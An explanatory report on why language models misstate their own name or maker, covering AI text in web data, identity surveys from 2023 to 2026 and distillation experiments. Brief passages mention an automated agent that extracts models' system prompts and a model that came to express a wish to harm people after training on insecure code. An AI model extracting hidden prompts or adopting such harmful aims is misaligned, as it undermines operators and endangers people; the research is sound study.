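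None of these estimates covers short forum posts or comments, because detectors do badly on short text. The estimates also don't show which model wrote a page, so a developer who knows that a quarter of an archive is model-written doesn't know which model's style a student might pick up from it.

Chatbot style is becoming more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, while 27 words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 per 10,000 to 26.0. The starting figures come from the few dated pages that were new in early 2023, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were about twice as positive in tone as other pages, but found no significant sign that writing styles across the web were converging.

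### Names in pretraining collections

Researchers can also search training collections directly. In July 2026 a group used Infini-gram, a tool for finding exact strings in very large collections, to count chatbot names in the pretraining data of OLMo 3. They found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of more than 900 to one. Timing probably explains part of this gap, since OLMo 3's web data stops in late 2024 and DeepSeek became widely known only with R1 in January 2025.

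The counts measure how much people write about each chatbot, not how much of its writing is in the data. A news story may mention ChatGPT twenty times without containing any of its output, and an essay that ChatGPT wrote usually won't mention it. Some matches aren't about chatbots, since "Claude" may refer to a painter and "Gemini" to a constellation.

Some pages contain both. Dolma 1.7, a later version of the collection described above, includes a conversation in which a person asks Claude why anyone should be interested in it. Claude answers that Anthropic trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. A model pretrained on this page can learn to associate the name, the maker and the style, because the page contains all three.

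### What filters can and cannot remove

Developers of open models publish how they clean their web data. The web data described in *Olmo 3* (2025) came from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from mid-2013 to late 2024. The developers first removed pages with banned words in their addresses, about 1% of the total. Simple rules brought the total removed to 76%, and a classifier that recognises English removed another 2.5%. For OLMo 2, they used web pages that a small classifier had ranked in the top 10% for quality, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). None of these steps is designed to detect model-written text, and there is no obvious reason why a fluent, tidy chatbot answer would score badly for quality.

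The growth rates in Visokay and colleagues' study imply that about 11% of web pages contained AI text at the start of 2025, just after the last web snapshot in OLMo 3's training data. Most of the snapshots in that data are older and contain far less AI text.

A filter for names or set phrases is easy to build. Deleting every page that contains "As an AI language model" would remove many disclaimers and refusals but little human writing, because people rarely use the phrase. Deleting every page that mentions ChatGPT would remove far more human writing, including news and textbooks about AI, and would still miss every chatbot answer that doesn't name its author. A filter that matches strings couldn't safely catch an answer that opens with "Certainly!", lists some risks in bullet points and suggests seeing a doctor, because people write all of those things too.

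Removing text by its style therefore requires a detector, which will make some errors. Suppose a developer ran Open Pangram over 1,000 English pages, 328 of which contained AI text, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate. At the error rates above, it would catch 236 of the AI pages, miss 92, and delete about 30 human ones. About one in eight of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. On pages mixing English with another language, the same filter would delete more than a quarter of the human writing.

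A cut-off date works better than any of these. A developer who uses only pages archived before 2022 gets almost no chatbot text, but the resulting model has no web data about later events.

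## What models say when asked who they are

Filters leave plenty of chatbot text in pretraining data, and some of it includes a chatbot's name. The simplest way to check whether a model has picked up such a name is to ask the model who it is. Users have posted odd answers to that question since 2023, and by 2026 researchers were asking well over a hundred models in one survey. A model can give its own name every time in one test and a rival's in another.

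### Stable and scattered false names

A single identity mismatch, where a model gives a name or maker other than its official one, doesn't reveal much, since a model picks its tokens partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Two numbers describe the pattern better. Suppose a model gives $n$ answers, of which $m$ are mismatches, and $m_k$ of those mismatches give the false name $k$. Then

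$$r = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad c = \frac{\max_k m_k}{m}$$

Here $r$ measures how often the model gives a false name, and $c$ measures how consistently it gives the same one.

A survey of 190 models in August 2026 found that some consistently claimed the same false identity, while others claimed many. When Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a false name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. The assistant versions of OLMo were similarly consistent in claiming to be ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a false name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common one made up less than half of them. The Kimi models seem to have learned a particular identity, while Perceptron Mk1 seems not to have learned any particular one. The share of false answers that give the most common false name, $c$, is only useful when there are many false answers, since a model that gives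 a false name only once in 320 answers has $c = 1$.

### Reported cases, 2023 to 2026

One of the earliest cases involved Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark told a user that its API ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and required an Azure account. Users discussed Spark on May 10, 2023, on V2EX, a Chinese forum for programmers, in a thread titled *科大讯飞的星火,貌似用的是微软的 API* ("iFlytek's Spark seems to use Microsoft's API"). *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Spark also appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted API details to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and attributed the answers to widely used training datasets, which can contain links to OpenAI's site.

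In December 2023, a user on X posted a screenshot in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declined a request because, as quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk's new Grok AI busted using OpenAI ChatGPT responses*, "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". According to Wccftech, the request concerned malicious code. The Hindu reported that other users then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on December 9. According to the Daily Dot, he said that the web is full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally collected some of it. He called the problem very rare, promised that future versions wouldn't have it and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

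Grok made an unusual identity claim when it cited another company's rules as its own while refusing a request. It never gave a false name, so asking models only for their names would not have revealed the claim.

In the same month, Google's Gemini Pro claimed to come from Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Wenxin chatbot (Ernie in English). 21CTO's *Why Did Google’s Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu’s Model in Chinese Chats?* describes how a user of the social network Weibo asked Gemini Pro about itself on Poe, a site that offers many companies' models. With no earlier conversation to influence it, the model called itself Wenxin and named Baidu's Li Yanhong as its founder. Poe could have added a hidden prompt, but similar reports came from Google's own services. Java High-Performance Architecture's *Is Google Gemini Echoing Baidu?* describes a test through Google's API on December 16 that repeatedly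 gave the same result. Both accounts are technology blog posts, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

Li and colleagues list a related case involving Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. A user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and Bard answered yes. It then answered that Google had not developed it, and gave the same answer when the user switched to English. The first question suggested the false answer, which was still in the conversation when the user asked the later ones.

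DeepSeek V3 is the best-known case. Shortly after its release in December 2024, users found that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* quotes its reply when asked which model it was: "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." On December 27, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer posted that he had asked eight times and got ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek V3 three times. With only eight answers, the 95% confidence interval for how often it claims to be ChatGPT is about 31% to 86%. A March 2026 survey of 102 models, which used a wider range of questions, found an identity mismatch in 16% of DeepSeek V3's answers.

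The same survey found that Kimi K2.5 gave a false identity in 39% of its answers. It sometimes introduced itself as Claude, from Anthropic, in reply to a plain "hi". Its successor, Kimi K3, also sometimes claimed to be Claude. On July 17, 2026, researchers asked it who it was, with an empty system prompt, and it answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. When they asked again on July 20, it answered Kimi all ten times, and it didn't claim to be Claude in any of 40 answers across four test conditions. If the true rate had still been 40%, ten correct answers in a row would have had about a 0.6% chance. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

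Users reported in June 2026 that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called itself Claude. The researchers who tested Kimi K3 in July asked GLM 5.2 the same question ten times, also with an empty system prompt, and it called itself GLM every time. In 14 answers to less direct questions about its origin, it named OpenAI as its maker twice and never named Anthropic.

The reports and the test don't necessarily conflict. Ten correct answers are compatible with a true rate of false names of up to about 28%, using the same interval method. Users also talk to models in longer conversations and through other companies' software, which may add hidden instructions. The safest reading is that GLM 5.2 seldom gives a false name when asked directly but may do so in other settings.

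Anthropic's models give false names too. In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to be ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another, but it gave no false names in English. In the August survey, a Claude model asked in Chinese about its maker called itself Qwen, from Alibaba. One OpenAI model gave its name as Google Assistant in French, and another named Anthropic as its developer in Chinese.

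### Four surveys

Li and colleagues published the first systematic survey in November 2024. They collected questions about identity from the internet and had a language model write variations, for a total of 77. They put these to 27 models and counted a model as failing after one wrong answer, at which point they stopped questioning it. Seven models, or 26%, failed. The 27 included both open and closed models, although Neowin described the result as about a quarter of proprietary models. The paper reports two failures among the 12 closed models in its text but three in a table.

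The survey covered six kinds of confusion, including models claiming the wrong maker, linking to another company's API, claiming abilities they lacked and describing themselves too vaguely. False statements about the maker made up 63% of the confusion found, while models hardly ever gave a false name. Most of the models date from 2023, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated agent that tries to get models to reveal their system prompts. When they tested it on 41 models in January 2026, they incidentally found that eleven named a developer other than their own. Five models named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one depending on the question. Under further questioning, six of the eleven never named the right developer, two sometimes did, and three corrected themselves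 when the agent pointed out which company's API it was using.

Some of these claims have a reasonable basis. One of the models that named DeepSeek was TNG's R1T Chimera, which is derived from DeepSeek's weights. Its answer was wrong about its developer but right about much of its lineage.

The March 2026 survey sent 102 models 32 questions and greetings in English and Chinese, repeating some to get 56 answers from each model. A program searched the answers, and any reasoning the model had written out, for the names of other models and companies. The researcher's write-up gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models with a mismatch. The correct figure is probably 38, because the write-up also lists 64 models that always identified themselves correctly, and the two add up to 102. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest mismatch rate, at 77%.

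The largest survey, from August 2026, asked each model eight short questions in eight languages, repeating each question five times per language, for a total of 320 answers. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the name or maker in each answer. About 60% of the 190 models gave a false name at least once, but only 8% of all answers contained one, and the median model gave one in fewer than 1% of its answers.

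The median is far below the overall rate because a minority of models gave most of the false names. Half the models gave false names in less than 1% of their answers and contribute less than half a percentage point to the overall 8%, so the other half must average at least 15%.

| Survey | Models | Questions per model | What counted as a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, November 2024 | 27 | Up to 77, ending at the first failure | Wrong name, maker, links, abilities or description | 7 models (26%) |
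| Zheng and colleagues, January 2026 | 41 | Up to 20 attempts, with more for models that failed | A different developer | 11 models (27%) |
| March 2026 | 102 | 56 | Another model's or company's name in the answer or reasoning | 36 or 38 models (35% or 37%) |
| August 2026 | 190 | 320 | A name outside the model's own family | About 60% of models; 8% of answers |

### Why the rates can't be compared

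Reading down the last column, it looks as if false names became more than twice as common between 2024 and 2026. But a model that answers more questions has more chances to give a false name. If it does so with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one false name in $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to two invented models and the number of answers in three of the surveys.

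| Answers | Model with $p = 0.3\%$ | Model with $p = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 56 (March 2026) | 15% | 94% |
| 77 (Li and colleagues) | 21% | 98% |
| 320 (August 2026) | 62% | Almost 100% |

A model that gives a false name three times in a thousand would probably pass the March survey and fail the August one without having changed. Real models don't err at the same rate on every question, so the choice of questions also matters. Still, the calculation shows that the 60% figure is largely a result of asking 320 questions. The share of answers with a false name doesn't rise with the number of questions in this way, but only the August survey, out of the four, gives that share for all models together.

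The surveys also counted different things. If GPT-4 called itself GPT-3, Li and colleagues would count it as a mismatch, but Zheng and colleagues would not, because OpenAI made both. The August survey probably wouldn't either, because it compared family names. The March survey used a text search, which could record a mismatch when a model's reasoning mentioned ChatGPT only to note that the model isn't ChatGPT. Ryan Greenblatt, who tested Kimi K3 at about the same time as the July researchers, found hidden reasoning of this kind, which mentioned OpenAI as a maker the model should avoid claiming.

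Two surveys of "current models" can also get different results simply because they tested different models. Li and colleagues included three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI never trained as an assistant. Zheng and colleagues included six community fine-tunes, and one of the models that failed was ByteDance's Seed 1.6. The March survey left out ByteDance's Seed models because every available provider added hidden prompts to them.

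### What changes a model's answer

How often models give a false name depends heavily on the language. In the August survey, they did so least often in English and most often in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave false names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models gave none in Chinese but had high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Testing in only one language can therefore miss these errors. One plausible reason for the differences is that developers check most carefully in the languages their customers use, but that wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 made mistakes only in Chinese.

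The wording of a question can matter as much as its language. Zheng and colleagues questioned Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, in several ways. It claimed to be DeepSeek-R1 when asked to reflect on its own design and GPT-4 when asked to play a role. It named StepFun only when they appealed to authority, for instance by citing a compliance rule. Microsoft's Phi-4 identified itself correctly except when they appealed to authority, when it claimed to be an OpenAI model. No single way of asking gets a correct answer from every model. Greenblatt also found that most of Kimi K3's claims to be Claude came from one phrasing of the question.

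Questions that suggest an answer need a control, since some models agree with almost anything. The August survey asked models whether they were each of ten real chatbots, leaving out their own family, and whether they were Meridian-4, Solace or Cobalt, which are invented. How often a model agrees to the invented names shows how often it says yes to any name. Models agreed most often that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none agreed that they were Mistral or Llama. Bard's agreement that Baidu had developed it is hard to interpret because there was no such control.

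A hidden system prompt can replace the name a model gives. In the July experiment, researchers added one line to the system prompt telling a model it was another chatbot. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and assigned name, the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the name Kimi in all ten runs. Kimi K3 accepted the name Claude in only five of ten runs, although it had used that name without prompting in four.

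A company that sells access to a model can add such a line without telling the customer. The August researcher checked for this by sending very short messages, such as "hi", and looking at the provider's token count. A count above ten suggested that the provider had added text. Only 180 of the 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, had at least one provider that passed. Filtering out added text makes the survey a better test of the models themselves, but it also makes the results less representative of what ordinary users see. Most chatbot products have a system prompt, which can make a model give the right name every time even if it would give a different one without the prompt.

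A provider can affect the result even if it adds no prompt. The August researcher tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through several providers that passed the check. Rates of false names were about the same on Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter and Amazon's service. On Google's Vertex service, Opus 4.8 gave false names significantly more often, while Sonnet 4.6 gave them slightly less often, though the Sonnet difference could be chance. It isn't clear why, but providers may run the same weights with different software or at lower numerical precision, and a small shift in probabilities could be enough to change a name.

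Developers also change their models after complaints, and they have good reason to. In Li and colleagues' survey of 208 chatbot users, 49% said a false identity would make them disappointed with the company behind the model. By the time the same researchers tested Spark, it had no identity problems and answered every question about its identity with the same prepared sentence. This shows that iFlytek dealt with the question, but not whether Spark's other answers still carry traces of ChatGPT.

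Some fixes block an answer without correcting it. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, found that Gemini Pro's API stopped with an error whenever the prompt or the answer contained "OpenAI", "GPT", "Baidu" or "Ernie", but not when it contained "Anthropic" or "Claude". A survey run through that API would have found no claims to be Baidu's model, even if the model was about to make one, but could still have found claims to be Claude.

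Test results should therefore include the test date as well as the questions asked. On July 17, 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four answers out of ten, but a survey that began on July 20 would have recorded it as giving its own name.

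## How a student takes a name its training data never mentions

Moonshot may have stopped Kimi K3 from calling itself Claude, but that doesn't explain how K3 got the name. A student can pick up a false name in three ways. Its training records may state the name, as the ibuprofen answer did. It may default to the name of the assistant that its pretraining data mentions most. Or its training answers may be in the style of a chatbot that appears in its pretraining data, and it may adopt that chatbot's name along with the style. Deleting every training record that names a rival addresses only the first of these.

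### Stated names and default names

Early research focused on what students copy from their teachers. In January 2025, Lee and colleagues listed identity among the traits that students inadvertently inherit through distillation. Copying explains this well when a developer collects chatbot answers in bulk and leaves in the ones where the chatbot introduces itself.

This explanation works less well for some of Kimi K3's claims. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) cites a test by Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the opening of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then gave dated version labels for Claude, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never use these labels for themselves, so K3 can't have learned this from Claude's own introductions. The labels do appear in code that calls Anthropic's API, and K3 may have picked them up there.

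A model can take a default name without any contact with the teacher. Soon after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it, according to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, the August 2026 survey of 190 models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the March survey, attributes this to early training data, which contained few examples of real AI assistants. Later data covers many chatbots, so the default may now depend on the context. The August survey suggests that a model will associate chatbot text in Chinese with DeepSeek, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself DeepSeek in that language. But a Claude model in the same survey also called itself DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, where the link is less obvious.

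### From a style to a speaker

The idea that a student infers a name from a style rests on a broader account of what post-training does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They say this account isn't new and credit several earlier writers.

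The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats training as evidence. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability for each possible character $h$. Each training record, a prompt $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, raises the probability of characters who would have answered that way and lowers the rest. In symbols, for a set of records $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

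The probability that the model gives a particular name is then

$$P(\text{name} \mid D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{name} \mid h)$$

The last factor, the probability that a given character uses a given name, comes from pretraining. The records in $D$ can therefore change the name the student uses without containing that name.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model initially gives odds of twelve to one that an unnamed assistant is ChatGPT rather than Claude, and that each training answer is on average 5% more probable coming from Claude than from ChatGPT. After 50 answers, the two are about equally likely. After 100, Claude is ahead by about eleven to one, since $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ and $131/12 \approx 11$. The true shift would be slower because real training answers repeat much of the same evidence. A commenter on *The persona selection model* points out that fine-tuning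 only approximates this kind of calculation and usually gives each new example more weight than a pretraining document.

Marks and colleagues discuss two experiments in which models made similar inferences. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. In the other, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. A student that calls itself Claude would be inferring in the opposite direction, from a way of writing to a name.

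For this to work, a model must have learned which chatbot writes in which style, as recent models have. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which lab's model had written it, without giving them a list of labs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight labs, accuracy was at most 35%, and the models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. The models tested were already trained as assistants and are newer than most students in the experiments below, so the result makes it plausible that base models have learned this too, but doesn't establish it.

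Another objection to the persona account is that it can explain any result. *The persona selection model* describes a model that began to express a wish to harm people after being trained to write insecure code, and explains the change by saying that such code suggests a malicious author. A reader replied in the comments that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers, so the account would have fitted equally well if the model had stayed harmless. A co-author answered that the code in that experiment looked deliberately bad and that nobody could have told the opposite story about the bird names. The reader agreed that the bird example was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. An account of false names should likewise be tested on results that could have contradicted it.

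### One thousand answers with no names in them

In July 2026, the group that counted chatbot names in OLMo 3's pretraining data also ran the main test of this idea. They took everyday requests from No Robots, a public set of prompts with human-written answers, and left out prompts with system messages and the category in which the assistant plays a chatbot character. They then collected new answers to the remaining prompts from six teachers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

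A text filter removed any record whose prompt or answer contained identity or AI-related information. It dropped about 1.2% of records, mostly because of their prompts. The researchers kept the first 1,000 records from each teacher and made a matching control set from the original human answers.

They fine-tuned each student with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At 64 records per update, one pass through the data takes only 16 updates. Finally, they asked each student 22 identity questions, eight times each and without a system prompt, and had GPT-4.1-mini sort each student's 176 answers by the name or maker mentioned.

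The control is needed because fine-tuning on any answers changes a base model's behavior. The table shows the results for the base version of OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights.

| Teacher | Claim counted | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers | Effect of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% | +25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% | +50 points |
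| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% | +51 points |

Training on human answers alone raised the share of answers in which the student claimed to be GPT by 20 points, although no chatbot had written any of the training answers. The student named some model more often (62.5% of answers, up from 50.0%), and GPT made up 72.7% of those names, up from 51.1%. The default seems to explain this, since the records taught the student to answer as an assistant and the assistant it knew best was ChatGPT. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the whole 45-point rise to GPT-4o's answers.

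The Claude result is stronger evidence that the student infers its name from style, because the default identity can't explain it. The student claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after fine-tuning on human answers, and more than half the time after fine-tuning on Claude's answers to the same requests. The researchers also asked, "who do you work for lol". In one example, the student fine-tuned on human answers replied that it was an AI with no job. Seven times out of eight, it named OpenAI after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers and Anthropic after fine-tuning on Sonnet 4's.

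The researchers call the work exploratory. They trained each student once, with a single random seed and an untuned default learning rate. With 22 questions, small differences mean little. Sonnet 5's lead over Sonnet 4 in the table, for example, comes from two answers. A rise of 50 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Which students and teachers show the effect

If the name comes from pretraining, a base model that has never read about Claude should not start calling itself Claude. The researchers tested this on nine base models, and the results mostly fit the prediction. Every model except Pythia, an older open model whose training text predates ChatGPT, called itself GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The later models, including OLMo 3, also called themselves Claude more often after training on Claude's answers. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, from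 the newest group, called themselves Gemini more often after training on Gemini's answers.

The pattern could have other causes, since newer base models differ from older ones in more than their training text. The larger versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5 also took on GPT-4o's and Sonnet 4's names more readily than the smaller ones.

The names students gave are better evidence of where those names came from. Students seldom named their actual teacher and tended to name an older, more famous model from the same family. A large Qwen3.5 model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It named a Claude 4 model more often than any other student did, but in only 12 of its 115 claims to be Claude. Older version numbers are common in web text, so one would expect this pattern if students recognised the family's style and took the rest of the name from pretraining.

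The same reasoning may explain why newer teachers generally had less effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 write less like the ChatGPT and Claude of the pretraining data, so a student is less likely to recognise them. GPT-5.5's answers had almost no effect on OLMo 3. But Sonnet 5 affected it as much as Sonnet 4 did, which suggests that at least one student can still recognise the newer Claude's style.

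Results varied much more among ten models that had already been through post-training. Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed. OpenAI's own GPT-OSS only became more likely to say it was GPT, and Inkling changed only after training on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the large Qwen3.5 model changed the most. The Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers as released, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after one training pass through Sonnet 4's answers.

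### Rewriting the answers

The researchers tested whether models picked up the name from the style or the content of Sonnet 4's answers. They took three of the post-trained models that had responded most strongly to Sonnet 4, and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English without headings, bold type or lists. An answer that sorted place names by country under headings became a string of short, ungrammatical sentences with much the same facts.

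After fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, two of the three models showed almost none of the earlier effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 still called itself Claude 28 points more often than its control, down from 66 points. For that model, the content of Claude's answers seems to explain some of the effect. It isn't possible to tell from this test which part of the style mattered for the other two, because the rewriting changed vocabulary, grammar and layout together.

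Other inherited traits seem to survive rewriting better. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite their teachers' answers, and the students' willingness to accept harm to people still depended on which teacher had written the originals. Their rewriters did not have to use caveman English, so the two tests differ in how drastic the rewriting was as well as in the trait they measured.

### When one chatbot imitates another

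In ordinary distillation data, each answer has the style of the model that wrote it. Researchers separated the writer from the style in *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (August 2026). They first repeated the earlier experiment with three students (a Qwen3.5 base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS) and three teachers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). On average, a student named its teacher's family 17.1 points more often after training on the teacher's answers than after training on human answers, and results across the nine pairs correlated at 0.825 with the original ones. Only the Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's answers went the other way, claiming to be GPT 25 points less often, and the researchers could not explain why.

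They then asked each teacher to write like one of the other two. In half of the 36 combinations, the prompt named the chatbot to imitate, and in the other half it included three unlabelled examples of that chatbot's answers. If surface style determines which name a student gives, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude should become more likely to say it is Claude.

The students wrote more like the imitated chatbot. A classifier's score for that chatbot rose by 13.7 points on the teachers' answers and by 10.6 points on what the students later wrote about unrelated subjects. But the students' claims to be the imitated chatbot rose by only 0.3 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to +2.2. They still named the family of the model that had written the answers, 17.7 points more often than after training on human answers.

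Incomplete imitation could explain some of this. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still gave its highest score to the model that had really written the data, so the students may have recognised features that the imitation had left in place. But prompts with examples changed the teachers' style more than three times as much as prompts with a name, without making the students claim the imitated name more often. The researchers ran the strongest case, in which Gemini copied GPT from examples, three times per student. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while their claims to be GPT fell slightly, possibly by chance.

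So a student that writes like Claude won't necessarily say it is Claude. If it infers its name from style, it must rely at least partly on something other than the features these classifiers measure. That could be a subtler habit of the teacher that survives both a style instruction and a filter for names, though the researchers stress that they haven't identified one. This would make the effect more like experiments in which traits pass through lists of numbers, although ordinary answers have plenty of visible style.

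DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, DeepSeek-V3.1's claimed identity shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points if the prompt named Claude and 15.9 points if it gave examples, even though the examples changed Gemini's writing more. Both experiments suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1 responds to something in Claude's answers beyond their surface.

### Teaching a model its own name

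Developers usually deal with false names through identity post-training. They add training records in which a user asks the model who it is and the assistant gives its official name and maker.

In the persona account, such a record is very strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the answer "I am Qwen, made by Alibaba" has a probability of 0.9 for a character called Qwen and 0.001 for Claude. A single record then favours Qwen by 900 to one, which offsets about 140 of the earlier answers that each favoured Claude by 5%. This example shows why a few identity records can outweigh a large amount of borrowed style. The result can be an assistant that writes like Claude and calls itself Qwen.

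The July results fit this explanation. A smaller Qwen3.5 and a Gemma 4 model both took on their teachers' names much more readily as base models than after post-training. Lee and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 made fewer false claims after post-training. But post-training includes much besides identity records, and neither comparison isolates their effect. Some developers may also add identity records before post-training. Two Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, which suggests that Alibaba included such records in their pretraining data.

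Identity post-training makes a model more likely to give the right name, but doesn't remove what it learned about other chatbots. In the August imitation experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS gave their own names very consistently at first, but did so much less often after fine-tuning on only 1,000 human answers that never mentioned a name. Fine-tuning on model-written answers caused a smaller drop, possibly because human answers look less like those of any assistant, including the one whose name the model had learned.

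When GPT-OSS trained on GPT-4o's answers identifies itself as GPT more often than GPT-OSS trained on human answers, some or all of the gap may come from the human answers weakening the model's original identity. The imitation researchers therefore compared their students mainly with students trained on the same teacher's normal writing.

A model may also learn its name well in one language and poorly in another. Qwen2.5 gave no false names in Chinese, as one would expect if its developers wrote most of their identity records in that language, though there may be other reasons. Heavier post-training might also weaken the inference from style. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short page about the research, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like characters from their pretraining data. Evidence from 1,000 answers and 16 updates may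 then be a poor guide to a model that has been through months of reinforcement learning.

### Why replacing names is not enough

Swapping a developer's own company name into another chatbot's answers helps, because the ibuprofen record then teaches the student that name. But the swap doesn't change answers that never mentioned a maker, and the July experiment shows that such answers can still lead a student to claim the teacher's name.

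Removing the style as well has drawbacks. Few companies want an assistant that speaks like a caveman, and a gentler rewrite may leave the cues in place, as the imitation experiment suggests. Tang and Yen also found that rewriting sometimes shifted students' choices in ways that depended on the rewriting model, so a student trained on one teacher's answers after another model has cleaned them may be influenced by both models.

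The better remedy, on this evidence, is to train the model on enough records that contain its own name, in every language its users speak, and to test it again after any later training, including training by customers. A company that adapts an open model to its own work might train it on a thousand answers written by its staff, none of which names a chatbot, and find that the model then gives its own name less reliably.

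## Does claiming to be another model prove distillation?

A model can stop identifying itself correctly after training on text that no chatbot wrote, so a wrong answer to "who are you?" doesn't always come from distillation. Many people still treat it as proof of distillation. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* later described this as a signal that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Anthropic.

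The argument that a developer distilled another model, T, has two premises. The developer's model claims to be T, and a model would be unlikely to claim this unless its training data contained T's output. Anyone can check the first premise by asking the model what it is often enough, without a system prompt. The second is harder to check, and most of the dispute is about it.

The conclusion that a model was distilled from T is also vague. It could mean that some of T's answers were in the training data, that the developer deliberately trained on them, or that the developer collected them in breach of T's terms of service, and a false name can't show which of these happened. Sets of Claude's answers circulate on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so a developer could deliberately train on them without ever opening a Claude account.

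### Other explanations for a false name

Developers crawl much the same web, so if chatbot text on web pages were enough to make a model call itself Claude, many recent models should do it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made such a comparison when he probed Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while a Qwen model and a GPT model never did in 48 answers each. If K3 and Qwen called themselves Claude at the same rate, a gap that large would arise only about 1% of the time.

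That counts against the idea that recent web text makes any model call itself Claude. But it doesn't show that K3 learned from more of Claude's text than Qwen did, because Alibaba may have trained Qwen more thoroughly to use its own name.

Training a model not to use one false name can make another more common. Greenblatt found that not claiming to be made by OpenAI came up three times as often in K3's hidden reasoning as not claiming to be made by Anthropic, which suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mainly against calling itself ChatGPT. Suppose a hypothetical model calls itself ChatGPT 60% of the time, uses its own name 30% of the time and calls itself Claude 10% of the time. If training removes the ChatGPT answers and leaves the other two in proportion, the model will call itself Claude 25% of the time, without training on any more of Claude's text.

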